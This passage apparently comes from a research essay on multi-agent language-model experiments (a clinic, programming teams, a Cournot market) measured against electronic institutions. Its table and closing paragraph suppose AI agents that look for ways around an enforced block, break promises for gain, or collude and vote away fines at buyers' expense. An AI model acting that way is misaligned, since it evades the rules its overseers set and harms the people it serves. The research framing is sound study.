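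The results on communication also seem to conflict. Group chat did not reliably help the programming teams, and at the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other (81.0% compared with 69.5%). But with the shared computing budget, teams without messages reached only 7% of the best possible value. The clinic's agents could still coordinate through shared patient notes and a calendar. A shared record, which AMELI also kept, may be more useful than an additional messaging channel.

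Several parts of an electronic institution are missing from these experiments:

| Part of an institution | Nearest test | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Safety lead, team lead | Roles that outsiders' agents must respect against their owners' interests |
| Norms | Constitution, safety document, clinic instructions | The same rule at different costs to the agent |
| Sanctions | Fines and suspensions in the Cournot market | Fines without advice, and fines that a real owner pays |
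| Regimentation | Block on early checkout | Agents that look for a way around it |
| Scenes and movement between them | None | An auction with and without enforced stages |
| Commitments | None | Agents that can gain by breaking a promise |
| Rule change | None | Agents that vote on the rules they follow |

Other work may fill some of these gaps. Paliskara and colleagues mention CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark that tests ways to sustain cooperation between language-model agents in social dilemmas. They note, however, that it measures game payoffs rather than results for a user.

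It would be interesting to let the firms in the Cournot market vote on its rules. Two firms that profit from collusion would presumably vote to abolish the fines, and the buyers, who pay the higher price, would have no vote because they were not players in the game.
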